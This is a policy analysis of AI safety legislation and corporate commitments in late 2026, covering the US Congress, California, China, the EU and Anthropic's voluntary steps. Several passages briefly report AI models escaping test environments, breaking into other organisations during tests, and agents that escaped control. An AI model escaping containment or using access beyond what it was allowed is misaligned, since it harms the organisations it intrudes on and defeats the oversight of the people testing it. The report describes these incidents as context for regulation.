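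Trump had rejected new guardrails, saying they would help China, and Common Dreams reports that he dismissed concerns about AI's dangers as "a hoax". China made companies label AI-generated content in 2025, according to Scripps News, but it has resisted the kind of strict regulation that would address the researchers' fears. Chinese officials called Amodei's proposal to pace AI development an American attempt to hold their country back.

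On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with no legal force under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. Reuters found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. The accord extended an approach Trump had chosen three months before Coxon's thread. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days and ruled out compulsory licensing. The thread and the replies to it may have sped up the accord, but they didn't persuade Trump to make anything compulsory.

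The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until Congress adopts comprehensive rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). No other bill comes so close to what the signers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for. Sanders invoked the researchers' warnings in early December, telling the Senate that many of the world's most knowledgeable people say the technology can't be controlled.

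In California, Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety in September. He convened a group of experts and told state agencies to speed up work on two bills he had recently signed. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Coxon may have contributed to the decision to speed up this work, but did not prompt the bills, which legislators had introduced in early 2025.

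On 18 November Newsom published the experts' recommendations, which are not binding unless the state adopts them. They would require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and let the state cap recursive self-improvement and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) carries an announcement that cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments, and growing concern about AI that builds its successors. Two years earlier Newsom had vetoed a milder bill. He may run for president in 2028, which gives him a reason to care what voters in other states think.

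### Stricter bills and a possible veto

The bills in Congress differ mainly in who would check the models and who could stop them. The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might not have applied to that break-in, which began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. It covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing.

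The American AI Security Act, a bill by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency up to 60 days to test a new model for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company could release the model anyway if the agency missed its deadline.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm others. It would also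 allow limits on how fast capabilities grow and let the government require meaningful human oversight, a requirement that could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

| Bill | Latest step by early December 2026 | What its sponsors cited, or what prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee since 23 July | The Hugging Face break-in, judging by the date |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Experts who doubt that people can control the technology |
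| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November | National security |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline on 19 November, then a discussion draft | Incidents, experts' warnings and public concern |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Outline on 19 November, then a revised bill | A model's hacking abilities for the first draft, and later voters' demands |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in early December | Warnings and AI agents that escaped control, in Schiff's September essay |

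None of the six is binding yet. Sponsors give mixed reasons, even for the same bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs mentions models that hack other companies and says that Americans are "rightly concerned". Her fellow sponsor Don Beyer cites recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Sponsors also choose reasons that will persuade colleagues, so a press release is better evidence of which arguments they think will work than of their own motives.

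Trahan's bill shows how an election can change a bill even when voters weren't thinking about it. Her June draft with the Republican Jay Obernolte would have stopped states from applying their own rules on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept such a clause. Trahan wrote that she backed the draft because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. Her November version would leave stronger state laws in place. By then her party had won both chambers, so she needed Obernolte less and might have made the same change even if no voters had been thinking about AI.

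From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans, and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican sponsor. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. That would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

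Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to seek common ground with the White House's March 2026 legislative framework. The framework calls on Congress to protect children, prevent surges in electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Trump is more likely to sign a law on those subjects, but it would do little about the risk of extinction.

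Voters' complaints about electricity bills may already be having an effect. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that tells the federal energy regulator to protect customers from the costs of data centres. No bill on controlling advanced AI had got that far. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill as one of several bipartisan efforts on data centres. The bill also changes the federal permit process, which some senators may care about more than household bills, so the vote isn't a clean test of Burstein's findings.

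Scandal can also prompt Congress to act. Lau and colleagues report that after a November scandal at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, members of both parties pushed to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, with support from both parties' House leaders. The scandal explains that push much better than a warning of extinction or the election does.

### How warnings reach officials and companies directly

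A warning can affect policy without persuading the public, for example if a senator reads it or the head of a company decides it is right.

Hatz and colleagues asked elected officials in American counties, cities and townships the same questions about AI in spring 2022 and in May and June 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% of 524 officials to 74% of 504, far more than chance could explain. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, compared with 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

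The second round of interviews took place around the time of the extinction statement and soon after the pause letter, so the warnings could have contributed. Hatz and colleagues point instead to the release of ChatGPT, though they allow that other events may have contributed. The officials' expectations also seem closer to everyday worries about technology than to the warnings. Asked about AI's effects by 2050, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. The general public became more worried over roughly the same period, so officials may have been reacting to the same news as everyone else, or to their own voters. The officials had little power over companies like OpenAI, and most thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

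The Senate offers better evidence that researchers' warnings reached politicians directly, rather than through public opinion. On 13 September, five days after Coxon's resignation, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote of the experts and executives sounding the alarm, "We must heed their call". He represents California, where many AI companies are based, and said he had been hearing about the existential threat for years. Three days later Chris Van Hollen, a senator from Maryland, also cited the fears of the people who build the technology when he called for a slowdown. But Schiff had proposed other AI measures before that September, and both senators knew that voters were uneasy about AI, so their statements can't show what they would have done without Coxon.

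Warnings can also affect companies, and Anthropic is the best-documented example. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading laboratories, and international cooperation. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described what Anthropic had done since and set out five principles for a law.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October, six researchers from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's new models as Anthropic's own employees. After training a model, the company will wait 14 days before using the results to improve the capabilities of later ones. It has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security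 and alignment. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that Anthropic postponed using an advanced model internally and plans to move another 100 employees to safety work.

These steps came faster than any law could have. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

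It isn't clear how much credit Coxon deserves for Anthropic's steps. The first essay appeared four days after he resigned, but Amodei had expressed similar fears for years. In February Amodei told the New York Times that something would probably go wrong with some company's AI system. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations during tests, which gave him a more immediate reason to slow down.

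### Whether promises last without voters

A company can abandon voluntary steps that become expensive. Even Amodei has warned that people shouldn't trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Voluntary commitments are likely to be weaker than the rules that the same executives say they want, even if the executives are sincere. A company that waits alone loses time to its rivals, while a law would delay them all. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that a law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successors. On its own, Anthropic has promised to wait only 14.

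Some critics doubt that Anthropic will support strong AI laws. In October Politico published a draft federal law that the company had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the proposals in Amodei's November essay, but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was this draft, which attempted none of them. He predicted that the company would go on opposing strong laws, though he said he would love to be wrong. Anthropic can show whether he is right by backing or opposing one of the strict bills now before Congress.

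Culpepper would expect a gap like this between a company's essays and its lobbying. Many people read the essays, and few would have seen the draft if Politico had not obtained it. If the public loses interest, companies will negotiate the details of any law with a few legislators who depend on them for technical knowledge. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also warn that under case-by-case approval, companies could keep taking the same risks with the government's permission.

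A voluntary agreement can have some force if the government keeps up the pressure. The White House task force on superintelligence told developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and companies that want good relations with Trump have a reason to comply. Hashim and colleagues suggest that the MONITOR Act's compulsory approvals would mostly put into law what his administration already does. But that pressure depends on one president, and Biden's order lasted less than 15 months.

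Voters can make such rules harder to drop, even if some of them aren't thinking about extinction. The researchers in The Conversation argue that opposition to data centres gives Democrats an electoral reason to put AI regulation on their agenda. Some legislators may plausibly respond to anger about electricity with a broader law, though they could also respond by making electricity cheaper.

Organised pressure on Congress is also growing. In early December a group called Irreplaceable started a campaign to halt all development of the most advanced AI. The campaign, costing at least a million dollars, is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and several states had acted. Her institute has an interest in the outcome,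 but she may be right that state laws help, since companies facing different rules in different states have a reason to accept a single federal law.

### Europe's postponed rules

Legislators can delay even a binding law that the public broadly supports, as the European Union did with the AI Act it adopted in 2024. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed several of them. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review. Social Europe describes the delay as part of a wider push for lighter rules, whose supporters hoped to raise productivity, speed up science and gain military advantages.

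Majorities in all seven EU countries in Social Europe's survey wanted an independent AI regulator, but they didn't necessarily oppose the delay. Someone could want a strict regulator and also think that companies need another year to prepare. There is little sign that European politicians expected voters to punish them for the delay. Culpepper's account would predict this, because the delay was a technical change to a law that few people have read.

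The delay came six weeks before Coxon resigned, so it can't have been a response to him. The postponed rules mostly concern everyday harms such as discrimination. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. Those requirements had applied since August 2025.
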